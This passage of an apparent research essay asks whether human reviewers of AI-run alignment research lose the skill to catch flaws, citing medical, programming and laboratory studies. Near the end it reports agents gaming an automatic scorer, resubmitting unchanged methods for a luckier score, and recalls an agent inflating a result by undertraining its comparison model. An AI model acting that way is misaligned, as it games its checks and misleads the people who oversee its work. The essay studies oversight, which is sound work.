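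Endoscopy studies might also overestimate the risk for research review. An endoscopist has one chance to see a growth as the camera passes, and withdrawing the camera typically took nine or ten minutes in the Norwegian study. A lapse of attention should do less harm in research review, because the evidence remains available and a reviewer with enough time can check it again.

Adenomas are also much more alike than flaws in research are, so a single detection rate captures most of a doctor's decline in finding them. Reviewers could stay good at noticing leaked test data while losing the ability to tell that a comparison was unfair, much as the pilots kept control of the aircraft but lost track of where it was. An average detection rate across all kinds of flaw would hide this.

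Endoscopists also come closer than reviewers to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition. After they remove a growth, a laboratory tells them whether it was an adenoma, but they seldom hear about the adenomas they missed.

None of these studies measured anyone judging research, so any figure for reviewers is a guess. In the earlier example, a laboratory has 20 flawed results a month, and its practised reviewers catch 70% of them and let 6 through. If they declined by the same proportion as the Polish doctors, they would catch 55% and let 9 through. If they declined only as much as the experienced Norwegians, they would let through about 6.5. The earlier example assumed that their catch rate would fall to 50%, a larger drop than either of these.

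A laboratory would need a lot of data to tell which it was facing. It would need about 93 flawed results from before the decline and as many from after to have an 80% chance of detecting even a fall from 70% to 50%, by the usual statistical standard. At four flawed results a month, as in the early stage of the example, collecting the first 93 would take nearly two years. Planted errors could shorten that to weeks, but only for the kinds of error somebody had thought to plant.

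## Can junior researchers learn to review when AI does their practice work?

The experienced endoscopists were skilled before they started using AI, but a researcher who joins a laboratory where agents already write the code and run the experiments may never become skilled. This is called never-skilling. It is easier to study than deskilling because an experimenter can teach people something new, with or without AI, and test them the same day. Most of the experiments are about programming, which is also a large part of the practice work in machine learning.

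### Fifty-two programmers and an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 people who programmed in Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant, a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding bugs, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

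The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where the research took place. Both the summary and the paper call the AI group's score 17% lower, but the gap is 17 percentage points, which is about a quarter of the higher score. The paper's raw scores give a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 percentage points. If AI made no difference to learning, about one in a hundred such experiments would show a gap at least this large.

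The AI group gained little in exchange. They finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. However, all of them completed the second task, while four people in the other group ran out of time.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question, so this is weaker evidence than the overall result, but debugging is the part of the quiz most like reviewing. They think the people without AI learned more because they made more mistakes. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors, while the typical AI user ran into one. Some errors were only mistyped names, but others, such as leaving out the keyword that makes a program wait for a task to finish, came from misunderstanding Trio. Someone who has tracked down that kind of mistake without help can recognize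 it when it happens again.

Anthropic calls the participants mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and the AI group did worse on average at every level of experience. The experiment therefore shows what happens when competent people work with something unfamiliar. This makes it more relevant to alignment research, where even senior researchers can be beginners with a new method.

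### The AI users who learned anyway

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI users and sorted 24 of them by how they had used the assistant.

| What the person did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
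| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged 69%, about the same as those who had no AI, and the 12 in the top three averaged 33%. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious, or better programmers, and might have scored well anyway. Anthropic therefore claims no causal link. The groups, of two to seven people each, are also too small to rank the six approaches.

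Effort alone did not seem to help. Participants who typed out the AI's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it in, but scored no better.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects to part of this. He points out that the assistant was already dated, and that AI users who did not retype its code finished about 25% faster than people without AI. He accepts that people learn less from a task they delegate, but they may also complete more tasks. Someone who learns 75% as much from each task would learn as much overall by doing a third more of them.

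The AI group's quiz score was about 75% of the other group's. If quiz scores measured learning exactly, the AI group would have had to do a third more tasks in the same time to learn as much, but the two minutes they saved out of 25 would have allowed only about 9% more. Today's agents save far more time than that, but they also leave the user less to do, so users may learn less per task. Goedecke himself suspects that nothing really replaces working through code by hand. His other point, that companies pay engineers to deliver software and not to learn, doesn't apply to reviewers, because the laboratory needs their understanding.

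The study has more important limits than the age of its AI assistant. Participants took the quiz right after working with one library for at most 35 minutes, so it can't show what they would have remembered a month later or how they would have developed over a year. They received a flat fee and were told to work fast, which gave them little reason to learn. They used a chatbot. Shen and Tamkin expect that an agent, which does the whole task alone, would reduce learning further because people would not even have to think about what to ask, but they did not test one.

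The researchers also found it hard to keep people from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and explicit warnings in the second pilot reduced this only to about 25%. They had to change recruitment platforms and record screens to get a clean comparison.

### Why it matters whether students keep AI in the exam

Over whole courses, the effect on learning looks smaller. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming courses with 1,069 school and university students. It measured the effect of AI on exam scores as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. The combined effect was 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.47, so AI could on average have helped students a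 little, harmed them a little or made no difference. Shen and Tamkin's result is about −0.74 on the same scale.

That average combines two kinds of exam. In three of the studies, students who had learned with AI could also use it in the exam, and they did much better than the others (g = 0.76, interval 0.24 to 1.28). In the other seven, nobody had AI in the exam, and the students who had learned with it did no better than the others (g = −0.06, interval −0.36 to 0.24). An exam with AI measures the student and the tool together, so a student who has learned nothing can pass it if the tool is good enough.

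Reviewers will have AI tools at work, so an exam with AI may suit them, provided it measures how much the person adds. Suppose an AI checker finds 80 of 100 flaws. A junior who agrees with everything it reports also scores 80, and looks better than a colleague who finds 60 flaws unaided. But if those 60 include 10 of the 20 that the checker misses, the colleague and the checker together find 90. A laboratory would see this difference if it tested both juniors with the checker switched on and counted only the flaws the checker missed.

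The meta-analysis contradicts Shen and Tamkin less than the averages suggest. Maier and colleagues stopped searching for studies in early December 2025, before *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* came out. The results they included varied so much that a loss as large as Shen and Tamkin's would be unusual among them but not implausible. Students in courses also have teachers, weeks of practice and an exam they want to pass, unlike participants in Shen and Tamkin's single paid coding session. Only four of the ten studies were experiments, and many did not control how much students in the AI group used AI, which would tend to shrink any effect, good or bad.

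In two programming experiments by Lehmann and colleagues (2025), people with and without a language model learned equally well on average, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026). But the average hid large differences. People who had the model produce solutions covered more material but understood less of it, while those who asked it for explanations understood more.

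### Tutors that give answers and tutors that give hints

People's choices about how to use AI may reflect differences that already existed between them. Experimenters can avoid this problem by varying the tool itself, as Bastani and colleagues (2025) did with high-school mathematics students. According to Yao's summary in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), access to an ordinary ChatGPT interface raised students' grades on practice problems by 48% but lowered their grades on a later exam without AI by 17%. A second version that gave hints also raised practice grades, and students who used it did no worse on the exam.

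This is the best evidence that the kind of help matters, not only the kind of person who asks for it. It also shows that assisted work can badly mislead a teacher, who would have seen practice grades rise by almost half while the students were learning less. The hints prevented this harm, but in Yao's account they did not make students do better on the exam than classmates who had no AI.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, instead varied the penalty for using help. They gave 124 people logic puzzles in which five rules fixed the order of six objects. Participants first solved puzzles alone. All three groups then worked for another 20 minutes, during which two of them could click a button to reveal where one object belonged. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each click lost 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. Finally, everyone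 worked alone again.

People seemed to improve less when AI help was cheaper. Between the first and last rounds, the group without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, the group with expensive help by 1.66 and the group with cheap help by 1.32. The difference between no help and cheap help is statistically significant only by a lenient test, and all three groups ended up equally accurate. But the group with cheap help was clearly slower at the end, taking 112 seconds a puzzle compared with 92 for the group without AI.

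Wu and colleagues also measured how long people worked on a puzzle before they first asked for help. Those who spent a larger share of their time working alone improved more, but the number of requests did not predict improvement. The researchers did not control how long people waited, so more determined people might have both waited longer and learned more. The help button also gave part of the answer without explanation, so the study is a poor guide to the effects of assistants that explain.

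### Practice that looks the same from outside

Yao explains these results with a simple model of practice, z = L(e, a), where z is a person's resulting skill at working without AI, e is their own effort and a is how much they use AI. The model assumes that people learn more from each hour of effort when they use AI, but also that L(0, a) = 0, so someone who makes no effort learns nothing however much AI they use. Two programmers who submit identical code might therefore end up with very different skills if one made much less effort. The second assumption is probably too strict, since people can learn something from reading a good solution.

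Yao looked for the pattern in real practice by following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming exercises and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site does not record AI use, so Yao inferred it from users solving more problems at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts and making fewer quick corrections. For most users, stronger signs of AI use went with slower improvement. Users one standard deviation higher on the measure gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, or about 6% of the average gain. Among users who had reached the finals of two elite contests that forbid AI, the link was smaller and could have been due to chance. In one of those contests, among teams that started competing after AI coding tools appeared, those whose members had shifted further towards these signs did slightly better.

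Yao thinks that people who use AI in place of practice rarely get through qualifying rounds without it, so the finalists are mostly people who use AI to practise better. The data fit this, but they can't show that AI caused either result. Good programmers also solve problems at the first attempt without AI, and the timing of the change in how people practised did not closely match the release of the main AI tools. Even if this interpretation is right, Yao can't tell whether the contests select people who already practised well or give people a reason to practise well.

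Autor and colleagues' (2026) three-month experiment on patent lawyers, which Yao also describes, suggests that using AI can improve some juniors' skills and weaken others'. AI improved the lawyers' drafting while they had it. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than colleagues who had not, but junior lawyers showed no average gain. More of these juniors did badly than in the comparison group, but more also did well. A laboratory that looked only at the average might conclude that AI had left its juniors' skill unchanged.

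### Trainees who did better after learning with AI

One study from medicine supports the opposite conclusion. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six newly trained endoscopists in Poland. Three had learned colonoscopy with an AI system that drew a box around suspected polyps, and three had learned without it. The researchers then looked at the first 1,000 examinations that each doctor did without AI after training. The AI-trained doctors found an adenoma in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3% (95% confidence interval for the difference 2.9 to 7.6 percentage points). The AI-trained doctors also had a higher detection rate for sessile lesions, which are flatter and easier to overlook (12.5% against 7.1%).

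The interval is narrow because there were 6,000 patients, but only three doctors trained with AI. Doctors differ widely in how much they find, as the Polish and Norwegian studies of experienced endoscopists showed. Even if each of the three AI-trained doctors had found more than each of the other three, luck alone would produce that ranking one time in 20. The study was also retrospective, so the groups could have differed in talent or teaching from the start.

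If the benefit is real, the way these trainees worked could explain it. They still steered the camera and searched the bowel themselves, in at least 500 supervised examinations. The AI pointed out things they might have missed while those things were still in view, which gave them the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for good intuition. Orzeszko and colleagues think the frequent alerts taught the trainees to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. The AI-trained doctors did take about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, although the time was missing for 38% of examinations.

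Learning from a research agent that hands over a finished experiment is very different from learning with the endoscopy system. The nearest equivalent to that system would be a program that monitored an experiment as a junior researcher ran it and highlighted a suspicious loss curve, leaving the researcher to find out what was wrong.

### What is known about doctoral students

There is much less evidence about doctoral students in machine learning, the people most likely to become reviewers of alignment research. Castellacci and colleagues share Feng and Liu's worry that students who hand their coding and analysis to AI will miss the practice that teaches them to judge results. They add that handing over this work is the sensible choice for a student short of time.

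Castellacci and colleagues also address the objection that people raised the same worry about calculators and statistical software, yet quantitative reasoning survived. They answer that those tools took over a narrow step, whereas AI can also take over the thinking around it. A student using statistical software still has to choose the test, but an AI agent can make that choice too, and a badly chosen test is one of the flaws a reviewer would have to catch. The answer is reasonable, but they offer no measurements of doctoral students' skill to support it.

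The largest survey is about attitudes. In *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, Angelini and Lyrvall (2026) analysed answers that 3,785 doctoral students in science and medicine gave to the journal *Nature* in mid-2025. Of these students, 53% used AI for their research daily or weekly. The largest group (44%) were fairly comfortable using it to follow and summarise other people's papers but much less comfortable using it to analyse data or design experiments. Another 34% were uncomfortable with all of these uses, and 16% were comfortable with all of them.

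This is mildly encouraging, because many students seemed reluctant to hand over the work that teaches them most about judging results. But they may delegate it anyway when a deadline is close. The respondents were also volunteers from many fields, and they answered before today's agents existed. The survey had no question about how they felt about having AI write code for their experiments, which may be the most important question in machine learning.

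Google Summer of Code pays newcomers to contribute to open-source software under a mentor. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws on discussions from the mentors' mailing list and interviews with 15 mentors and administrators. Mentors could no longer tell from a newcomer's code what the newcomer understood. One chose an applicant whose proposal looked good and later found that the person could not use basic programming tools. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and received an answer written by AI.

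Mentors responded by spending more time checking and less time teaching, and one organisation left the programme because it could not keep up. These are the mentors' impressions, and the researchers did not interview or test any newcomers. Still, these impressions suggest a second way AI can interfere with training, because even a junior who wants to learn needs a mentor who can see what they have misunderstood and has time to explain it.

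None of these studies tested whether doctoral students in machine learning could find the flaw in a flawed result. They therefore don't show whether students who rely on agents review worse than those who don't, or by how much.

### Who juniors learn from

The economist Enrique Ide worries more about whom juniors work with than about what they practise. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy in which people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each novice does routine work for one expert, picks up that expert's tacit knowledge and becomes equally skilled in the next period. The best experts spread good practice because each of them trains several novices at once.

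When machines take over some of the routine work, the best experts need fewer novices. The novices they no longer need find jobs with weaker experts, who can now afford to hire them. Output rises at first because machines are more productive than novices at these tasks and more experts are working. But the next generation has learned from worse teachers, so it passes on less skill.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best expert has a skill of 10 and runs two projects that need five novices each. All ten novices become experts with a skill of 10. If machines reduce the need to three novices per project, the expert trains only six. The other four train under an expert with a skill of 6, so the average skill of the ten falls to 8.4, even though every novice still has a job and does hands-on work.

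In Ide's model, novices cannot solve the problem by paying to train with the best expert. They have no savings, and they cannot borrow because banks cannot repossess knowledge. They can offer only their labour, which automation has made less valuable.

Automation can also have the opposite effect if it lets the best experts take on more projects. In the example, an expert who went from two projects to four would train 12 novices instead of ten. Ide thinks early evidence on AI fits a loss of training places better, because employment has weakened for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. But he acknowledges that nobody has yet tracked where those workers went, and his model is theoretical, with no measurements of its own.

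The model is a reason to watch who trains junior alignment researchers, as well as how many a laboratory hires. If the best researchers direct agents instead of students, newcomers may still get jobs and run experiments, but learn from people who are worse at noticing when something is wrong. The effect would take time. If OpenAI reached its March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher, most human reviewers then would have trained before agents did much of the work. A shortage of well-taught reviewers would matter more if the handover came many years later.

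### Who finds the mistake

The uses of AI that seem to build skill leave the learner to work out what is wrong. The endoscopy trainees saw a box on the screen and had to decide what was in it. The students given hints still had to solve the problem. In Shen and Tamkin's study, people who asked the AI only about concepts ran into many errors and fixed them without help.

In that study, the people who wrote some code themselves but repeatedly asked the AI to check or repair it had the lowest scores, averaging 24%. They did worse than those who had the AI write everything, and took the longest. With four people in each group, the ranking could be luck, but a plausible explanation is that these people left the AI to diagnose errors, which is the part of programming closest to reviewing.

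The same choice arises when a junior researcher reads an agent's results. In the earlier PGR example, an agent raised its score by undertraining the comparison model. A junior could ask the agent whether the comparison was fair and accept its answer. Or the junior could first guess what the comparison model ought to score, notice that its reported score of 85 is below the 90 in an earlier report, and then ask the agent how it trained the model. Both approaches use AI, but only the second gives the junior practice in the judgement that reviewers need.

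Juniors might learn to review by looking for mistakes in an AI system's work, without running many experiments themselves, provided someone told them which flaws they had missed. Participants in these studies instead learned by doing a task, with varying amounts of help, and no study compared them with people who had spent the same time looking for an AI system's mistakes.

In Shen and Tamkin's study, people who stayed involved by asking the AI only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything. But OpenAI's agents already carry out some research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and a junior researcher who did such a task by hand to learn from it would have to spend that time.

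## What is happening to skill and review inside AI laboratories?

Anthropic (2025) gives a detailed account of how AI affects skill inside a laboratory, based on a study of its own staff in August 2025. The company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 transcripts of work with Claude Code, its coding agent. Staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half used it every day to find and fix errors in code.

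Most still kept design decisions and anything that called for "taste", and delegated work that was boring, unimportant or easy to check. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work, though some may have taken that phrase to mean no checking and others light checking.

Many also said the boundary kept moving, and the transcripts support this. Between February and August 2025, the share of Claude Code use for design or planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9%. The longest run of actions Claude took without human input grew from an average of 9.8 to 21.2. People may have checked less, or Claude may have needed fewer corrections. The transcripts don't show which, because they don't record whether anyone read the code afterwards in another program.

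Some staff delegated tasks in areas they knew little about if the tasks seemed simple. One security engineer illustrated the risk by describing a solution Claude had proposed as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer would suggest. The engineer said it took experience to see the problem.

### The paradox of supervision

Several people worried about losing what they used to learn by accident. One explained that fixing a difficult bug by hand meant reading documentation and code that turned out to be irrelevant to the bug but taught them how the system worked. Claude goes straight to the bug, so they no longer learn this. Another used to explore every setting of a new tool but now asks Claude, and has to look up answers to colleagues' questions that they could once answer from memory.

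These worries are behind what Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision", the idea that using Claude may erode the skills needed to supervise it. One employee worried more about supervision than about their own abilities, because without the skills to supervise AI they could no longer use it safely. Some employees occasionally did a task by hand to keep in practice, even when they knew Claude could do it.

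Others were not worried, for different reasons. One said AI still made them think problems through and had helped them learn faster in some areas. A second had lost only less important skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code well. A third agreed that their skills were fading but thought they "could come back if they ever needed to". A fourth rejected the idea of getting rusty because it assumed coding would one day go back to the way it was.

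The fourth person is right that the ability to write code matters less if nobody writes it by hand again. But the laboratory would still need people who can tell whether an agent's code is correct, and the worried employees thought this takes the same skills. The third person may also be right, but someone who has to approve a result today can't wait weeks for a skill to return, and would first have to notice that they had lost it.

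### Later accounts from the laboratories

Agents have since taken on much more of the work, and some staff now say they hardly read what the agents write. Bodkin and colleagues quote several such statements from 2026. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that human researchers were "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research driven by models. He barely looked at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that staff had no real choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read the output of another. Roon thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

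Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, said in July that the company was at a stage where people manage only by exception. Google has said that AI generates 75% of its new code and that engineers approve it, but approval doesn't show how closely they read it.

These are remarks by individuals, and Selsam made his in a personal statement about the risks of AI, where he was arguing for a position. The remarks are better evidence that people have stopped reading code than that they have lost the ability to judge it.

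Staff also seem to talk to one another less. In the 2025 study, one person sent 80–90% of their questions to Claude, and a senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues asked for help less often. About half of staff, though, saw no change in how they worked together. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’*, reports that Fiona Fung, an engineering leader at the company, observed something similar. This could affect reviewing as well as morale. Collins learned to judge physics by talking to physicists, and his knowledge went out of date when he saw less of them.

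### Lost learning outside the laboratories

Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software*, asked programmers to rate 26 statements about their work twice, once for programming with AI and once for programming without it. Ratings ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They analysed answers from 48 people, mostly software engineers, recruited through a university and online communities.

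| Statement | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| I search documentation or forums | 4.19 | 2.46 |
| I step through code with a debugger | 3.92 | 2.69 |
| I have control over the design | 4.54 | 3.38 |
| I talk through technical problems with colleagues | 4.00 | 3.06 |
| I review other developers' code | 3.92 | 3.25 |
| I lose track of what code is supposed to do | 2.85 | 3.73 |
| I find and fix bugs | 4.15 | 4.04 |

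The programmers felt they fixed about as many bugs as before but did much less of the searching and stepping through code that people usually do to find them. Perhaps they now ask AI for the diagnosis. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people who repeatedly did that learned least. Mali and colleagues conclude that it is "unclear what learning is being done by engineers" beyond learning to work with AI. Their survey shows that some opportunities to learn have shrunk, but it did not test knowledge, so it cannot establish what anyone failed to learn.

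People with at least five years' experience reported an average drop of 0.64 points across the 26 statements, compared with 0.10 for newer programmers. The experienced group may have given up more, or they may remember the old way of working too fondly. Opinions about AI can affect such ratings. Nine other people who had never programmed with AI expected it to lower their rating for finding and fixing bugs by 1.78 points, whereas users reported a drop of 0.10.

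### What reviewers can't know about themselves

Both surveys relied on volunteers. Anthropic's respondents also gave their names and were judging their employer's product, and Anthropic warns that they may have exaggerated its benefits. That possible bias makes their admissions about fading skills somewhat more believable, but the company quotes both worried and unworried employees without saying how many there were of each.

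Even honest answers can't reveal a detection rate, because people can report that they have stopped debugging by hand but can't count the errors they missed. In the earlier example of 20 flawed results a month, reviewers whose detection rate fell from 70% to 50% would catch ten instead of 14. They would also catch about ten if their detection rate stayed at 70% and the agents improved enough to produce only 14 flawed results. The two cases would look the same to the reviewers, and the second explanation is more flattering to them.

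People misjudge even things they could measure with a clock. Anthropic mentions a trial by METR in which experienced developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed. According to Mali and colleagues, the trial covered 16 developers and 246 tasks, and the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI.

Records of reviewers' activity avoid this problem. Bodkin and colleagues analysed code changes in the public repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. Among accepted changes with no sign of AI use, a human other than the author reviewed about 80%, both in early 2024 and in the three quarters to mid-2026. But by June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 46% of its early 2024 level for changes without signs of AI use and 36% for changes with them.

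Over the same period, the typical regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code. Multiplying 2.8 by 46% gives about 1.3, so reviewers may be writing at least as many comments as before, spread over far more code. This calculation is rough because the two figures cover different sets of changes. If it is right, reviewers are short of time, and the figures provide little evidence about whether they have lost skill. Comments might also have become rarer because the code had fewer faults. None of these records comes from a leading laboratory's private code, where review may be quite different.

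### Two research questions, answered by agents and judged by experts

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on how people judge AI-run research, from reviewers who knew the subject unusually well. The team took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

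One question, from the UK's AI Security Institute, was whether developers can measure and control a model's personality traits by changing its weights. This question is close to alignment research. The other, from the University of Toronto, was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But both reviewers rejected the results. On a scale from 1 to 6, David Africa gave the personality paper a 2 and Viet Nguyen gave the paper on changing data a 1.

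The reviews don't describe how the two men found each flaw, but the objections give a fair idea of what they had to know:

| Paper | Flaw | What a reviewer needed to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | The agent trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting typical words | Careful thought about the measure |
| Personality | The agent left out a comparison with a model trained on general instructions | Knowledge of which comparisons such experiments need |
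| Personality | The training texts were few, which probably explains why no harmful behaviour appeared | Experience of how hard that behaviour is to produce |
| Changing data | The agent tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that none could work | Basic logic |
| Changing data | The recommended method was the same as an earlier one, or part of another | Familiarity with the earlier papers |
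| Changing data | The main text and the appendix described different tests | Close reading of both |

The agents' own AI reviewer also objected to the measure of personality and to the leap from a few failed signals to a general conclusion. But it listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and the agents added caveats when they should have started again. The experts were better at recognising which problems mattered.

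Nguyen also knew from working with such signals that they don't work, which he could not have learned from the paper. The agent's conclusion may therefore have been roughly right, although its argument was bad. A reviewer who had never tried the signals could have rejected the argument but would not have known what to believe instead.

Kirgis and colleagues say they could study only two papers because each review of this kind takes days of an expert's time. Both reviewers had also already spent months on the same question. A laboratory whose agents produce hundreds of results could not review them all this way, and if agents also chose the questions, it might have nobody who had worked on them.

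### How much two rejections can show

Before the trial, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators how likely the agents were to produce an acceptable paper. The median answer was 30%. If that was correct and the two attempts were independent, both would fail 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so the two rejections are weak evidence against that estimate. Even agents that succeeded three times in four would fail twice in a row about 6% of the time. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same problems when tried on the second question, which makes bad luck or faulty software a less likely explanation for the failures. But Kirgis and colleagues could not test what was then Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited its use for AI research.

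The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Africa remarked that the agent's paper missed the point of his own paper. Kirgis and colleagues concede that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, so they published the reviews for others to check.

These papers were easy to reject, which is the trial's main limitation as a test of reviewer skill. The agents disclosed their negative results, and Nguyen praised how thoroughly they had documented the limitations. A more dangerous paper would look sound but contain one serious flaw. Nobody knows how many flaws the two reviewers missed, so a detection rate can't be calculated from the trial. The trial also didn't include reviewers who had stopped doing research, so it can't show whether such reviewers would have done worse.

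### The measurement that is missing

No laboratory appears to have published repeated measurements of how well its reviewers find flaws without AI. Bodkin and colleagues report that no leading laboratory has published any measure of whether people understand what its agents produce. OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on how often people intervene in an agent's work, but these don't measure understanding, because someone may intervene either because they understood the code and found a mistake or only because the program crashed.

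Anthropic also has an internal survey on how staff use its models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and details of how it followed up with participants, but did not make them public. Repeating such a survey could show how opinions change, but it would miss the same things as the 2025 study.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes other measures, such as how researchers divide their time and how many researchers a company employs. These would show whether a laboratory has enough people and hours for review, but not how well those people review. The paper also suggests checking how much review known defects had received, as Bodkin and colleagues explain. That would test reviewers on real flaws, but only on those that somebody eventually found. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 flawed results and only two of the other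 six are later found, they will appear to have caught 14 of 16, or 88%, when the true figure is 70%.

A laboratory could avoid this with regular tests on planted errors, as Gan and Gan propose. But Anthropic's staff were already relying heavily on Claude in August 2025, so a first test now could not show how much skill they have lost.

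## Can tests, reruns and formal proofs replace a reviewer's judgement?

If software could determine whether a result is sound, a laboratory would have less reason to worry about its reviewers losing skill. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence that it sometimes can. The researchers had agents do alignment research and used automatic scores instead of human opinion to judge the results.

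### Ten failures with automatic scores

Chen and colleagues chose ten familiar ways that models misbehave, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and complying with jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes using it on a small open model, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. It then read the other agents' results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

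Three to five benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, covered each failure. For each one, the program worked out how much of the possible improvement the training had achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that went from 0.5 to 0.8 on a benchmark with a perfect score of 1 would have closed 60% of the gap. The program combined the benchmarks by taking the geometric mean of the shares closed, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so agents could not succeed by fixing only the easy part of a failure.

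For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did well in Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios and tries to provoke misbehaviour over several turns of conversation.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, after working on them for up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not see a score and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But for a laboratory short of skilled reviewers, the more important result is that nobody had to judge the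 ideas to find the good ones.

In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues tested something close to the plan in which each model helps align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 had used scores on that same audit to choose the training data, so the 65% may overstate how well the model would do on a different audit.

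Chen and colleagues stress that they studied only failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Their results may not carry over to open-ended research that people struggle to supervise. Agents have no score to improve if a failure has no benchmark, perhaps because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. Other failures may appear only when a model works for days, so testing hundreds of remedies would be slow.

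The experiment also relied on human judgement before the agents started. For each candidate benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 questions and 25 answers to check that the official answers were right and that the model was misbehaving rather than misunderstanding the question.

### What reruns, held-out tests and fixed plans rule out

The earlier PGR example, in which an agent reached 84% only by training the comparison model too little, shows how far such checks go.

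A reviewer could start by rerunning the agent's code. Getting 84% again would show that the agent had not invented the number or copied it wrongly. Repeating the run with different random seeds, which set details such as the order of the training data, would show how much of the result was luck. But the code would train the comparison model too little every time, so each rerun would repeat the flaw.

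Luck matters more when agents can make many attempts. Chen and colleagues counted 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". An AI monitor flagged these cases and the model behind the agents confirmed them, so there may have been others. Luck can also inflate scores when no agent cheats. If 150 equally good methods were each scored with a random error that had a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high.

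A held-out test, which uses questions the agent has never seen, rules out methods that work only because the agent tailored them to the original questions. It also gives the winning method a new score that isn't inflated by the luck that helped it win, as long as nobody uses the held-out scores to choose the winner. Chen and colleagues used those scores to choose which leading methods to study further, so they treated Petri as the final test.

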